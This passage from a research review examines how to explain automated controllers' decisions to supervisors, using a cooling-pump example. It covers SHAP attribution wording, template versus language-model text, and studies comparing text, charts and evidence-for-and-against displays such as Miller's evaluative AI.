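**Which features to mention.** The pump has only three features, but many controllers have dozens. A common rule is to keep those with the largest absolute values. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026), for example, keeps four. This rule can leave out all the supporting features or all the opposing ones. Suppose three features each add 0.15 to the pump's score and nine others each subtract 0.03. The score is 0.58, not far above the threshold, but an explanation with the top three features would contain only supporting ones. Grouping related features helps, as does adding a final item for "all other inputs together".

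Ranked by absolute value, the pump's features are temperature, price and load. A sentence in that order would have to switch from supporting to opposing and back. Grouping the supporting features reads better but hides that price mattered more than load.

Rounding the attributions to one decimal place gives +0.4, +0.2 and −0.2. This makes load and price look equally important, and the total comes to 0.8 instead of 0.7.

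In a sentence, supporting features can follow "because" and opposing ones "although". The software needs the decision as well as the signs to write this sentence. If the threshold were 0.75, the pump would stay off with the same attributions, and the features would have to swap places, giving "The pump stays off because electricity is expensive, although the water is warm and a heavy load is on its way." The sentence should also describe each feature's value, since "because of the water temperature" doesn't tell the operator whether the water is warm or cold.

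A sentence can give the size of each feature's attribution as a score, a share or a word. A score has no natural unit, so "+0.35" will mean little to most operators. Expressed as shares, temperature accounts for 50% of the total push in both directions, price for 29% and load for 21%. Words such as "mainly" and "slightly" are easier to read but less exact.

A one-sided sentence for the pump might be:

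> Start the second pump because the water is warm and a heavy load is on its way.

An operator who knows that electricity is expensive today can't tell from this whether the controller took the price into account. Including sizes would make the explanation worse, because the two supporting attributions would take the score from 0.40 to 0.90 and make the decision look much safer than it was.

The two-sided version adds one clause:

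> Start the second pump because the water is warm and a heavy load is on its way, although electricity is expensive.

The operator now knows that the price counted against the decision, but not by how much. The same words would fit a price attribution of −0.01, which hardly matters, or −0.40, which would leave the score exactly at the threshold. "Although" may also suggest that the objection has already been dealt with. Neither sentence shows which features were decisive or how they combine, because the attributions don't show this either.

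A fuller version could give the score, the threshold, the baseline and all three attributions. That would restore most of the missing information, but the reader would have to do arithmetic again, now without a plot to help.

### What experts and operators preferred

Darm, Alpturk and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation*, wrote explanations of a program's recommendations for a machine that crushes ore between two heavy rolls. The program recommends how much pressure to apply and how fast the rolls should turn. It uses 22 inputs, 20 of which describe the mix of particle sizes in the ore.

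The baseline is the machine's previous operating point rather than a long-run average. The attributions therefore add up to the change the operator is being asked to make, and those for pressure are in bar, a unit operators use every day. This avoids much of the difficulty with the pump's abstract score.

In the published example, the operator has asked for less output and a slightly coarser product, and the incoming ore is also coarser. The program recommends reducing the pressure from 125 to 122 bar. The explanation attributes a reduction of about 3.5 bar to the coarser product and an increase of about 0.5 bar to the coarser ore. GPT-5, a language model, turned the numbers into text. Its opening summary includes the opposing reason by saying that the system recommends backing off "even though the feed itself is coarser", a phrase that summarizes all 20 particle-size inputs.

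Two process engineers and a specialist in the machine gave informal feedback on the explanations. They generally found them helpful but skipped the detailed breakdowns and looked for the recommendation. The researchers concluded that an explanation should begin with a one-sentence summary of what to do. The researchers had included the raw SHAP values for transparency, but removed them because the values did not help readers new to the method. The experts preferred "73% of max speed" to raw units, and "165 bar" to "166.8 bar".

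Three people's preferences are weak evidence, and Darm and colleagues plan a formal study. Still, the habit of skipping the breakdown matters for two-sided explanations. Readers may miss an opposing reason that appears only in the details, so it is safer to put it in the summary.

An earlier experiment, reported in *Explainable Autonomy* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018), compared different wordings of explanations for what unmanned underwater vehicles do. Operators cannot see these vehicles directly and may have only an unreliable connection to them. The 21 participants all worked with software for such vehicles, some as operators and others as engineers. They watched videos of three missions in which an operator asked, through a chat window, why the vehicle was or wasn't doing something.

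Each group of seven saw a different style of answer. For example, when a vehicle spiralled upwards, the short answer listed two possible reasons: it was getting a GPS fix, or it was moving to a safe depth. The detailed answer added that the fix came at the start of a survey and would improve the data. A third style gave only the most likely reason, in detail. Every reason had a label of high, medium or low confidence.

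| Style of answer | Self-rated gain in understanding (out of 7) |
|---|---|
| Several short reasons | 5.86 |
| Several detailed reasons | 5.31 |
| One detailed reason | 5.00 |

Several short reasons did significantly better than either alternative, but trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues suggest that experts already knew the details and found them distracting. The single reason was particularly weak in one video, where the most likely explanation changed as more data arrived and the system seemed to switch explanations. With several reasons on the screen from the start, the change was less surprising.

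These results support short wording but provide little evidence about opposing reasons, because the reasons in the study were competing guesses about what the vehicle was doing, and none counted against its action. They came from a model based on an expert's commentary on recorded missions, not from the vehicle's own calculations. The study measured understanding only through participants' ratings of their own.

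### Templates and language models as writers

The underwater system produced its text from templates, which are fixed sentences with blanks to fill in. Its customers, in the military and the energy industry, wanted explanations that didn't vary unpredictably. For the pump, a template might be "[Action] because [supporting features], although [opposing features]". Once the programmer has tested it, a feature with a negative attribution will always appear after "although".

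However, someone has to write a phrase for every feature and range of values, and the results can be repetitive. Readers may also miss the overall picture in a list of short remarks. In *Making SHAP Rap*, Chromik added template sentences to a table of loan applications, where red cells marked values that raised the predicted risk of default and green cells marked values that lowered it. The sentences appeared when the user pointed at a cell. Several of the 16 participants liked the simple language, but one wanted an executive summary for each application. Six participants did worse than random guessing when asked to predict the model's output for six new applications. The study had no comparison group without the sentences, so it cannot show whether they helped.

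Language models write more naturally and can connect features to one another, but they can also add claims that are not in the numbers. Yin, Lam and Watson (2026), in *Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation*, used GPT-5.2 to describe a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. The model received a signed value for each feature and a list of rules. According to the rules, the controller applies a strong negative force when the pole is rotating in the negative direction. The finished text adds that the force opposes the pole's motion. This is correct, because pushing the cart in the direction of the fall brings it back under the pole, but it is not in the rules or values. The engineer who uses the explanations in the study is imaginary, so the study provides no evidence of how real readers would respond to them.

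A reversed sign is a more serious problem. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, had five language models explain 400 unfavourable decisions about credit, promotion, schooling and admission to law school. The models received the three features with the largest SHAP values, including their signs. These are the shares of signs that each model described correctly:

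| Language model | Correct signs |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.4% |
| Mistral Large | 89.7% |
| Ministral 14B | 76.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.2% |

If errors were independent, about 4% of the best model's explanations and about 64% of the worst model's would contain at least one wrong sign. In 86% of the errors, a feature that had counted against the decision became a reason for it, so a two-sided explanation can unintentionally become one-sided.

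Van den Bulck and colleagues found two causes. One was that the language model sometimes wrote what was plausible instead of reporting the numbers it was given. In the employment data, having between one and five years of work experience counted in the employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini said it counted against them in 37 of 39 cases, explaining that longer experience goes with stability and commitment. This may be the worst kind of error for a supervisor, because a surprising sign can be the first clue that a controller has learned something wrong, and a language model that replaces it with a more plausible one hides that clue.

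In other cases, the model received no supporting features. For a third of the students assigned to remedial classes, all three top features pointed towards passing. A predicted failure risk of only 10% was enough for assignment, so the gap between baseline and threshold is probably the cause again. Two of the models produced explanations that presented strengths as risks and described some students who had never failed a class as having faced challenges in the past.

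Stricter instructions may not be enough to prevent this. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) gave a small language model (2.7 billion parameters) the four main factors in a credit decision, with their signs, and told it to write two or three sentences without numerals. They audited only one case, in which the model reversed three of the four signs. General expectations are also a poor guide to signs, because in their data income raised the predicted risk for some applicants and lowered it for others, in almost equal proportions. Pratama and Tseng conclude that software has to check the text after the model writes it.

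He and Martens built such a check. A language model extracts each feature's rank, sign and value from the draft. Ordinary code compares these with the SHAP table, and any errors go back to the model that wrote the draft. In one of their examples, the draft reversed the sign of the contribution from a student's weekend drinking, gave the wrong value for how often the student went out, and put two features in the wrong order. With the best of the five models they tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, three rounds of correction reduced the number of unfaithful explanations by 90%.

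The extraction method largely follows *How good is my story?* (2024). When Van den Bulck and colleagues checked 100 of its extractions by hand, six contained an error. Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024), in *Explingo*, instead had a second language model grade the text for accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness, but they found that grading remained difficult in complex domains. Standard automatic measures of text quality are no substitute, because circular text with no explanatory content can score as well on them as a real explanation, or better (*On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, 2026).

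Checking signs and values would not catch an added claim like the one about the pole, and each round of correction takes time that a supervisor may not have. For a controller with three features, a template is probably the better choice. A language model is more useful for turning 20 particle sizes into "coarser ore". If its text still fails the check after the last round, the display can show the bar chart instead.

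## Whether text or plots lead to better judgement

The operator of the cooling pump could see the three attributions as a bar chart, as a sentence or as both. People may understand one format better than another, like it more, trust the system more after seeing it, or make more correct decisions with it. The supervisor's job is to make correct decisions, but most experiments measure understanding, preference or trust. A fair comparison also has to give every group the same information. Otherwise a difference in the results could come from the explanation's content rather than its format.

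### Supervising a firefighting robot

The experiment closest to a supervisor's situation comes from a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Explainable AI for Human Supervision over Firefighting Robots* (Pietroianu, 2024). Forty people supervised a simulated robot in a burning office building. Half saw the robot's explanations as bar charts, and half saw the same information as text.

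Pietroianu gave the building 14 offices and 11 victims. Brutus could rescue mildly injured victims alone but needed a firefighter for critically injured ones. It could put rescue first, or put out the fires before continuing the rescue. The screen always showed six facts about the situation:

- the estimated time until the building collapsed
- the temperature compared with a safety threshold
- the number of victims
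- how fast the smoke was spreading
- whether Brutus had found the source of the fire
- how far Brutus was from that source

Brutus calculated how morally sensitive each situation was, and the explanation showed how it had reached that result. Brutus then either made the next decision itself or left it to the participant. Participants could change who decided.

| Average | Bar chart | Text |
|---|---|---|
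| Trust in the robot's ability (0 to 7) | 5.37 | 5.89 |
| Trust in the robot's morals (0 to 7) | 5.05 | 5.73 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (1 to 5) | 3.89 | 4.08 |
| Interventions per person | 0.80 | 1.10 |
| Interventions as a share of decisions | 6% | 8% |

Pietroianu concludes that text can improve both supervision and trust, and sees the text group's extra interventions as a sign of healthy scepticism. The evidence for this is weak. Pietroianu does not test whether the differences could be due to chance. A standard t-test on the published averages gives a p-value of about 0.02 for trust in the robot's ability and between 0.19 and 0.51 for the other four measures. With five tests, even the 0.02 is not convincing. The text group made 22 interventions and the chart group 16, and more than half of each group never intervened.

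The two groups also differed from the start, because Pietroianu tested the chart group first instead of assigning people at random. In the text group, 14 of the 20 participants had a bachelor's or master's degree, compared with 3 of the 20 in the chart group. The text group also scored higher on a questionnaire about general tendency to trust technology, and this alone could explain their greater trust in Brutus.

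The study's main problem is that it did not record whether an intervention was right. People who intervene more often may be catching more errors or making more needless changes, and larger, better-matched groups would not have shown which. The thesis also doesn't discuss the features that raised the sensitivity separately from those that lowered it, so it provides little information about two-sided explanations.

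### The same attributions as a chart and as sentences

*Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) presented the same signed attributions as both text and plots, though not in a supervision setting. The participants, 94 members of the public and 69 medical students, read about invented patients and saw each patient's risk of stomach or oesophageal cancer, as predicted by the QCancer algorithm. They rated the explanations but made no medical decisions.

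The attributions came from Occlusion-1, a simple method that changes one feature to its baseline value, leaves the others as they are, and records how much the prediction changes. The baseline was a healthy 40-year-old of the same sex. One patient, a 65-year-old woman who smoked heavily, had a predicted risk of 31.9%. Her difficulty swallowing had an attribution of +30.8 percentage points, so without this symptom her predicted risk would have been about 1%. Her body mass index was the only opposing feature, at −2.2 points.

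The chart showed these values as red bars for features that raised the risk and green bars for features that lowered it. The text listed them in sentences, each with the patient's value and the baseline value. In both formats, a short introduction explained what the percentages meant.

Each participant saw two patients with an Occlusion-1 explanation, in one of the two formats, and two with a SHAP chart. They rated how well they understood each explanation on a scale from 0 to 10:

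| Average self-rated understanding | Public | Medical students |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion-1 as sentences | 6.55 | 6.73 |
| Occlusion-1 as a chart | 5.49 | 6.81 |
| SHAP as a chart | 5.62 | 6.18 |

Only the first two rows compare formats with the same content. Members of the public felt they understood the sentences better than the chart, by about one point (p = 0.03). Medical students felt they understood both almost equally well. Neither group trusted one format significantly more than the other.

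To test actual rather than perceived understanding, Rago and colleagues also asked participants to pick the correct meaning of the percentages from four descriptions. For the Occlusion-1 explanations, their regression results imply that a typical member of the public had a 24% chance of choosing correctly and a typical medical student 39%, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers did not separate the chart from the sentences in this test, so we cannot tell whether the people who read sentences understood more.

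Most participants could still find the largest attribution. In the public group, 72% correctly named the most important feature for at least three of the four patients, as did 86% of the medical students. Many evidently found the right number without knowing what it measured. One wrong description was that each percentage is the feature's share of the predicted risk. But the six attributions for the patient above add up to 108 percentage points, more than three times her predicted risk. Occlusion-1 values, unlike Shapley values, do not have to add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline.

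The study's most consistent result is that people in both groups felt they understood the Occlusion-1 sentences better than the SHAP chart. But the two explanations differ in method as well as format. Rago and colleagues did not test SHAP as text because they could not see how to put its values into words both faithfully and clearly. The template sentences for the pump avoid this difficulty by leaving out both the numbers and any explanation of what they mean.

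### Predicting what the system will do

A supervisor who can predict a controller's next action has more time to stop it. In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) tested this ability in 231 people recruited online. The system was a simulated self-driving car on a three-lane highway. It followed a small set of rules from a collection of 200 that people had specified for earlier research.

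Participants watched the car drive for a minute, then saw four eight-second clips and chose what the car would do next from five options. They then answered the same four questions again, this time with an explanation of the car's rules. Each person received the complete rules in one of four formats: a tree diagram, a paragraph of text, a simplified text with indented lines, or program code.

The tree led to the best predictions. After adjusting for how well people had done without an explanation, those with the tree answered about 1.1 more of the four questions correctly than those with the paragraph, and about 1.3 more than those with the simplified text. Yet people rated the simplified text as more useful than either the tree or the program code, although the code led to better predictions than the simplified text on a score that took confidence into account. Trust did not differ significantly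 between the formats.

All four formats contained the same rules, but these described everything the car might do, whereas attributions describe one decision. A reader can follow the branches of a tree from the current situation to the car's next action. A bar chart of attributions has no branches to follow, so the tree's success is not evidence that bar charts would work too. Predicting an action is also different from judging it, since a person may correctly predict that a car will make a turn without seeing that the turn is dangerous.

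### Preference and trust

In the driving study people rated text more highly, but in other studies participants preferred visual explanations. In *Visual or Textual*, Ul Ain, Chatti and colleagues (2026) studied a system that recommends videos and articles to students based on the concepts they have marked as difficult. The visual explanations used coloured bands, word clouds and bar charts to show how similar each recommendation was to those concepts. The textual explanations gave the same similarity scores in template sentences.

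All 54 participants tried both formats, and 46 preferred the visual one. Many said it was quicker or easier to understand. Average trust was higher with the visual explanations (5.64 out of 7, compared with 5.28 for text), as was average satisfaction (4.21 out of 5, compared with 4.01). Participants' sense of control and their ratings of the system's transparency did not differ significantly between the formats.

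Both formats contained the same amount of information, but seeing it took more effort in the text format. The coloured bands were always visible, while readers of the text had to press a button to see the scores for each concept. Some of the visual format's advantage may therefore have come from not requiring a click. A text version with the main scores already on the screen would have made the comparison fairer.

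Ul Ain and colleagues conclude that the visual format produced more "appropriate trust", meaning that people relied on the system when it was right and recognized when it was wrong. Their questionnaire cannot show this, because they did not compare how people responded to good and bad recommendations.

These studies give no general rule about which format people trust more. Average trust was higher with text in the firefighting study and higher with visuals in the recommender study, but did not differ significantly in the driving study or between the two Occlusion-1 formats. The visual explanations also had little in common. People may like a colourful word cloud about videos and a bar chart about a collapsing building for quite different reasons.

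People's preferences also don't reliably show which format they understand. Rago and colleagues describe an experiment by Szymanski and colleagues in which lay people preferred visual explanations but misinterpreted them more often than textual ones. They also cite Nagendran and colleagues, who found no correlation between how well intensive care doctors said they understood explanations and how much the explanations affected their behaviour.

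### Catching wrong answers

The best evidence about decisions comes from a study that used puzzles. *GRAPHIONALE* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of showing 204 people a language model's reasoning. One was a graph with coloured lines connecting each statement to those that supported or opposed it. The other was text with headings and bullet points. The researchers produced both from the same argument, so both included reasons for and against.

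Some participants solved verbal puzzles, such as working out the order of seven objects from a list of clues. The others solved visual puzzles, finding the missing picture in a pattern. Each person answered 15 questions. After each answer, they saw the model's reasoning and could revise their response. For five of the questions, the model's reasoning led to a wrong answer.

This let the researchers count over-reliance, under-reliance and corrected errors separately. (They call the first two "over-trust" and "under-trust".) A corrected error means that the participant rejected the model's wrong answer and also chose the right one. The table shows how results with the graph differed from results with text, in percentage points:

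| Graph compared with text | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 14 lower | No significant difference reported |
| Under-reliance | No significant difference reported | 19 higher |
| Errors corrected | 13 higher | 23 lower |

With verbal puzzles, the graph helped people catch the model's mistakes only on hard questions, where it reduced over-reliance by 20 points and raised the share of corrected errors by 18 points. Each person saw four hard questions with wrong reasoning, so the graph prevented a little less than one mistake per person on average. With visual puzzles, the graph made people worse at correcting errors and more likely to reject correct answers, on both easy and hard questions.

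People gave higher ratings to the format that led to worse decisions, so choosing a format by asking users would have been a mistake for both kinds of puzzle. With verbal puzzles, they were less satisfied with the graph than with the text and found it harder to use, although it improved their decisions. With visual puzzles, they found the graph more engaging and more helpful, although it made their decisions worse.

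The experiment differs from supervision in several ways. The participants were taking advice, since they had already answered each question themselves. The puzzles involved no physical process, and nothing could go wrong while people were reading. The graph showed logical steps, whereas an attribution chart shows the size of each feature's contribution. Tracing a step to a false premise can expose an error that no list of attributions would show. The graph also shortened each statement and showed the full wording only when the user pointed at it, so the experiment did not purely compare a picture with text.

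Text can also make people too willing to accept an answer. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 healthcare practitioners examined chest X-rays with an AI system that sometimes gave wrong advice. The system explained its advice with heat maps on the image, sentences or both. Sentences led to significant over-reliance, and combining them with heat maps reduced it.

This study measured the outcome that matters most to a supervisor, but its sentences and heat maps differed in content as well as format. A heat map shows where on the image the system found its evidence, while a sentence can name what it found. The sentences may have persuaded people because of their format, or because they gave a medical reason that the heat map could not express. The result is a reason to be cautious about fluent text, but it does not show that describing the pump's attributions in a sentence would cause more over-reliance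 than showing them in a bar chart.

### Matching the format to the task

One explanation for these mixed results is cognitive fit, a theory that Iris Vessey proposed in 1991 to explain why graphs worked better than tables in some studies and worse in others. According to the theory, people solve a problem best when the format of the information matches the mental steps the problem requires. Otherwise, they have to translate the information first, which takes effort and can introduce errors.

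The pump operator's questions take different steps to answer. To find out whether the controller considered the electricity price, the operator only has to look for a mention of it, which a sentence provides. To see whether the price outweighs the load forecast, they have to compare two sizes, which is easy with bars. To see how close the score is to the threshold, they need the total, which neither a plain bar chart nor the template sentence gives. The theory therefore predicts that neither format will be better for every question.

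The driving study fits this account well. Predicting the car's next action means checking one condition after another, and the tree diagram lays out the conditions in that order. A paragraph contains the same conditions, but readers have to find the relevant ones and remember where they are.

The puzzle experiment also found that the better format depended on the task, but cognitive fit explains only part of the result. Wang and colleagues expected the graph to be less useful for visual puzzles than for verbal ones, but they did not expect it to do harm. They suggest that an argument graph suits visual puzzles poorly because it turns shapes and positions into abstract statements, which people then have to connect to the picture. However, the text version also describes the picture in words, so it should have had much the same problem. The graph's shortened statements may have been even harder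 to connect to the picture. Participants in both groups asked for markings on the picture itself, which would test the theory better.

Researchers could use the theory of cognitive fit to explain any result after the fact. They might say that a picture of an argument suits a visual puzzle because both are visual, or that it doesn't because the argument is abstract. To test the theory, they need to state which steps the task requires and which format should work best before they collect any data.

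Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, made such a prediction. They gave 134 managers in manufacturing and related industries simulated data about machines, alarms and maintenance. Some explored the data on a dashboard of charts, and others put questions to a chatbot. The researchers predicted that the chatbot's advantage would shrink as tasks became more complex, because people would have to remember and compare its separate answers. A dashboard keeps the information in view. These are the predicted accuracy scores from their statistical model:

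| Task | Chatbot | Dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 93% | 86% |
| Intermediate | 87% | 83% |
| Most complex | 47% | 50% |

The chatbot's advantage shrank significantly between the simplest task and the most complex one, where the dashboard had a small lead that could easily be due to chance. Managers also reported less mental workload with the chatbot, but this advantage shrank too. The two groups gave similar answers when asked whether they would act solely on what the interface had told them.

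The study supports the theory's prediction but is weaker evidence about text and plots. Both groups had access to the same data, but the chatbot found and combined it for its users, while dashboard users had to do this themselves. All the managers also did the tasks in the same order, from simple to complex, so practice or tiredness could have affected the later results.

Evidence from SHAP plots gives less support to cognitive fit theory. The waterfall plot's small advantage in adding up effects fits the theory, but in Collaris and colleagues' experiment people did worst on the same questions with the force plot, even though it shows the total for each side. A format may show exactly the information a task requires and still fail because people don't know how to read it. The theory is more useful for ruling out formats that hide necessary information than for predicting which of the others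 will work best.

For a controller, this suggests showing a short two-sided sentence above a bar chart that also marks the score and the threshold. The operator would learn from the sentence what counted for and against the decision, and from the chart how much each factor counted. This is a reasonable guess, but none of these experiments tested that combination with signed attributions.

### Differences between readers

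In the driving study, text became less effective compared with the tree as people's experience of computer science increased, both for predicting the car's actions and in the ratings. Only 46 of the 231 participants reported any such experience, and they rated it themselves. Still, the result is a reason to test displays on operators rather than on other engineers, because an engineer may find a diagram obvious that an operator has never learned to read.

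People's preference for learning from pictures or words is a poor guide to which format of explanation will help them. When Tambwekar and Gombolay asked about this preference, the answers had no significant effect on participants' predictions or ratings.

Some people enjoy thinking hard more than others, a trait that psychologists call need for cognition. In the puzzle experiment, the graph reduced over-reliance more among people with a high need for cognition. With verbal puzzles, it lowered their over-reliance by about 20 points, while people with a low need for cognition showed no reliable difference. But across both kinds of puzzle, the graph increased under-reliance more among people who scored higher on this trait. They may have become more critical of all the reasoning, right or wrong.

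Ul Ain and colleagues found no such effect on people's ratings of recommendations, but visual explanations did raise trust and satisfaction among people of average or high conscientiousness. They did not do so among less conscientious people, and they did little to raise trust among people who rely heavily on intuition. These were among four significant effects in 40 combinations of ten personal characteristics and four ratings. About two would be expected by chance, although the researchers report that the effects remained significant after a correction for multiple tests. Choosing control-room displays by personality would require much stronger evidence.

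Skill with data might matter more for supervisors. In the industrial study, managers with low data literacy scored about 12 percentage points higher with the chatbot than with the dashboard, while the other managers' scores did not reliably differ between the two. But the comparison Figliè and colleagues had planned, between managers with high and low data literacy, was not significant, and the managers assessed their own data literacy.

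Letting each supervisor choose a format in response to such differences could lead to worse judgement, since people in the puzzle experiment preferred the format that led to worse decisions. Tambwekar and Gombolay describe a 2024 study by Silva and colleagues that adapted explanations to each user. Participants followed wrong advice less often when the system balanced their preferences against their performance than when it used their preferences alone. The format each supervisor uses could likewise depend partly on how many seeded errors they catch with each one during training.

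All these comparisons assume that people read what is on the screen. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) studied how the presentation of explanations affects trust, and found that participants had not read all the explanations in detail. It also questions whether people need to read every detail to benefit. The engineers who reviewed Darm and colleagues' explanations of the ore crusher likewise skipped the breakdown and looked for the recommendation. If supervisors do the same, a chart and a paragraph with identical content may differ mainly in what a person notices at a glance. An experiment could measure this by recording where people look, for how long, and which wrong decisions they catch.

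## What changes when the opposing evidence is shown

The one-sided and two-sided sentences for the pump differ only in whether they mention the expensive electricity. The argument for mentioning it is that almost every decision, even a wrong one, has some features in its favour, so a list of only supporting features looks much the same whether the controller is right or wrong. Such a list may make a supervisor more willing to accept decisions in general, but it gives them little help in choosing which ones to accept.

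Opposing features vary more from one decision to the next than supporting ones. When there are hardly any, the decision was clear. When strong opposing features leave the score close to the threshold, a small error in one reading could have changed the outcome, so the supervisor has reason to check the decision. This helps only if the controller makes more mistakes in close cases than in clear ones. A jammed temperature sensor breaks that pattern, because a false reading of very hot water strongly supports the decision and far outweighs the opposing price, making a mistaken decision look clear.

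Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, describes the usual kind of explanation as persuasion, because it gives reasons for the recommended option and against the others. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) calls this approach "recommend and defend". Miller cites Rudolph's 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists, in which those who fixated on their first idea did badly and those who kept an open mind about every possibility did little better. The trainees who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. A supervisor also starts with a conclusion, the controller's, and has to test it.

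### Three kinds of opposing material

Experiments on opposing evidence have tested quite different things. At the cooling plant, the supervisor might see any of these:

- An opposing attribution: "Expensive electricity lowered the score by 0.20."
- Evidence for another option: "Half speed would use less power and could handle the load in the forecast."
- A counter-explanation, which is an argument that the system may be wrong: "The water may not be warm, because a second sensor reads four degrees lower."

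The controller has already subtracted the 0.20 for the electricity price. A supervisor who overrides the decision because electricity is expensive therefore counts the price twice, unless they think the controller gave it too little weight. The attribution is more useful for checking that the controller took the price into account and for seeing how much the opposing evidence offset the supporting evidence.

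Evidence for another option helps a supervisor who overrides the controller decide what to do instead. A counter-explanation most directly addresses whether the decision is wrong, and it can use information that the controller never had. Unlike attributions, which come from the controller's own calculations, a counter-explanation needs a second sensor, an expert's rule or a language model's guess.

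For a pump that is either on or off, opposing attributions and evidence for the other option amount to much the same thing.

### Miller's proposal

Miller proposes evaluative AI, a kind of decision support that gives evidence for and against each option and generally makes no recommendation. The user chooses an option to examine, looks at both sides, and moves on to another if the evidence for it is poor. Miller likens a system that makes recommendations to a friend called Bluster, who always gives an answer and then defends it, and evaluative AI to Prudence, who asks what you have in mind and points out its strengths and weaknesses. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they preferred, only three chose Bluster, though people's preferences are a poor guide to what improves their decisions.

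In Miller's main example, a doctor examines a skin lesion. The software narrows seven possible diagnoses to three. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, the screen lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for it. The asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour appear as evidence against it. The doctor can then look at the evidence for and against melanoma in the same way.

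Miller expects this to improve decisions partly because there is no recommendation for the user to fixate on. It also resembles how experts work. According to research by Klein and colleagues, they use intuition to narrow the options to a few and then look for evidence on each. Miller acknowledges that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that considering several options probably takes at least as much mental effort as reading one recommendation. The proposal is therefore meant for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, when the person has time to explore.

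A ship's officer with several minutes before a manoeuvre might have time to weigh the evidence, but an operator whose pumps switch on and off all day would not. A bigger difficulty is that the automated controller has already chosen an action. If it waits for approval, the screen could show the evidence for each option before revealing the choice. If it acts unless someone stops it, the supervisor needs to see the choice immediately, so the evidence can only appear beside it.

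### Weight of evidence

Evaluative AI needs some way to measure evidence. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, used the weight of evidence, which compares how likely an observation is if a hypothesis is true with how likely it is if the hypothesis is false:

woe(h | x) = log [ P(x | h) / P(x | not h) ]

Here h is the hypothesis, x is the observation, and P(x | h) is the probability of x if h is true. The weight is positive if x supports h, negative if x counts against h, and zero if x is equally likely whether or not h is true.

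Suppose engineers sort the cooling plant's old records into cases in which the second pump was needed and cases in which it was not. They then count how often three conditions occurred in each group. With logarithms to base 2, each unit of weight doubles the odds:

| Observation | Pump needed | Pump not needed | Ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm water | 80% | 10% | 8 | +3 |
| Heavy load forecast | 60% | 30% | 2 | +1 |
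| Expensive electricity | 10% | 40% | ¼ | −2 |

The weights add up to +2. Suppose the pump was needed in a third of all cases. The odds before looking at the evidence are then 1 to 2, or −1 as a base-2 logarithm. Adding the evidence gives −1 + 2 = +1, which means odds of 2 to 1 that the pump is needed, a probability of 67%. A one-sided list would leave out the electricity price and give odds of 8 to 1, or 89%.

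The starting odds matter as much as the evidence. If the pump were needed in only one case in 17, the same observations would raise the probability to 20%, even though they favour starting the pump on balance. Adding the weights also assumes that the observations are independent within each group of cases. Warm water and heavy loads probably occur together, in which case the sum counts some evidence twice. Le and colleagues made the same independence assumption about the features in their experiment.

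Their version also lets the user give each weight a multiplier for how much they think the feature matters. An operator who knows that today's load forecast is useless could set its multiplier to zero, which would lower the total to +1 and the odds to even. With more than two options, "not h" covers all the alternatives together. To compare half speed directly with full speed, the designer can put full speed in place of "not h".

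### Testing evidence for every option

Le and colleagues asked 302 people recruited online to judge whether houses had a low, medium or high price. Participants saw six features of each house, such as its age and location, and gave a probability for each price range. The statistical model's predictions were right for six of the twelve houses.

One group saw the prediction and the weight of evidence for it. The other two groups did not see the prediction. One of them saw the same weights as the first group, and the other saw the weights for all three price ranges. For these two groups, over-reliance means only that their answer matched an incorrect prediction.

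| | Prediction with its evidence | Evidence for the prediction only | Evidence for all three options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Under-reliance | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Brier score | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.61 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and what turned out to be true, so lower is better. People who saw evidence for all three options had significantly better scores than either of the other groups, and they took no longer. The d′ values are rough because they come from group averages, but they suggest that these people were also better at telling right predictions from wrong ones, and did not just agree less often.

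Hiding the prediction seems to account for the drop in over-reliance, because the drop was almost the same whether people saw evidence for one option or for all three. This is a problem for supervision, where the decision is normally visible. The evidence for the other options mainly helped people reach correct answers that the model had also reached. Weights of evidence can be positive or negative, so people in the first group could also see what counted against the prediction, yet they still agreed with 74% of the wrong predictions. The experiment had no group that saw only supporting evidence, so it cannot show whether a one-sided list would have been worse.

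Most controllers are also right much more than half the time. If the error rates in the table stayed the same, showing evidence for all three options would lead to more misjudgements than showing the recommendation once the model was right more than about 76% of the time, because the extra rejections of right predictions would outnumber the extra errors caught. For a controller that is right 90% of the time, the display would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong decision did at least about three times as much harm as overriding a right one.

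In a second experiment, 95 people explained their answers in writing. Those shown evidence for every option used it more, and several noticed when two price ranges had similar support. But for one house the evidence strongly favoured the wrong price range, and everyone in that group followed it.

### The same idea with signed SHAP values

In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) used explanations much closer to the pump's. The 375 participants, all in Germany, each judged four individuals, estimating the probability that each one earned more than the median income. They had 20 facts about each individual, such as age, education and whether the person worked part-time. The evidence for and against came from signed SHAP values, shown as bar charts with a written version below. Kornowicz added the text because people in a pretest had not understood the charts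 well.

| What participants saw | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 0.173 |
| Evidence for and against, no recommendation | 0.185 |
| No help | 0.200 |
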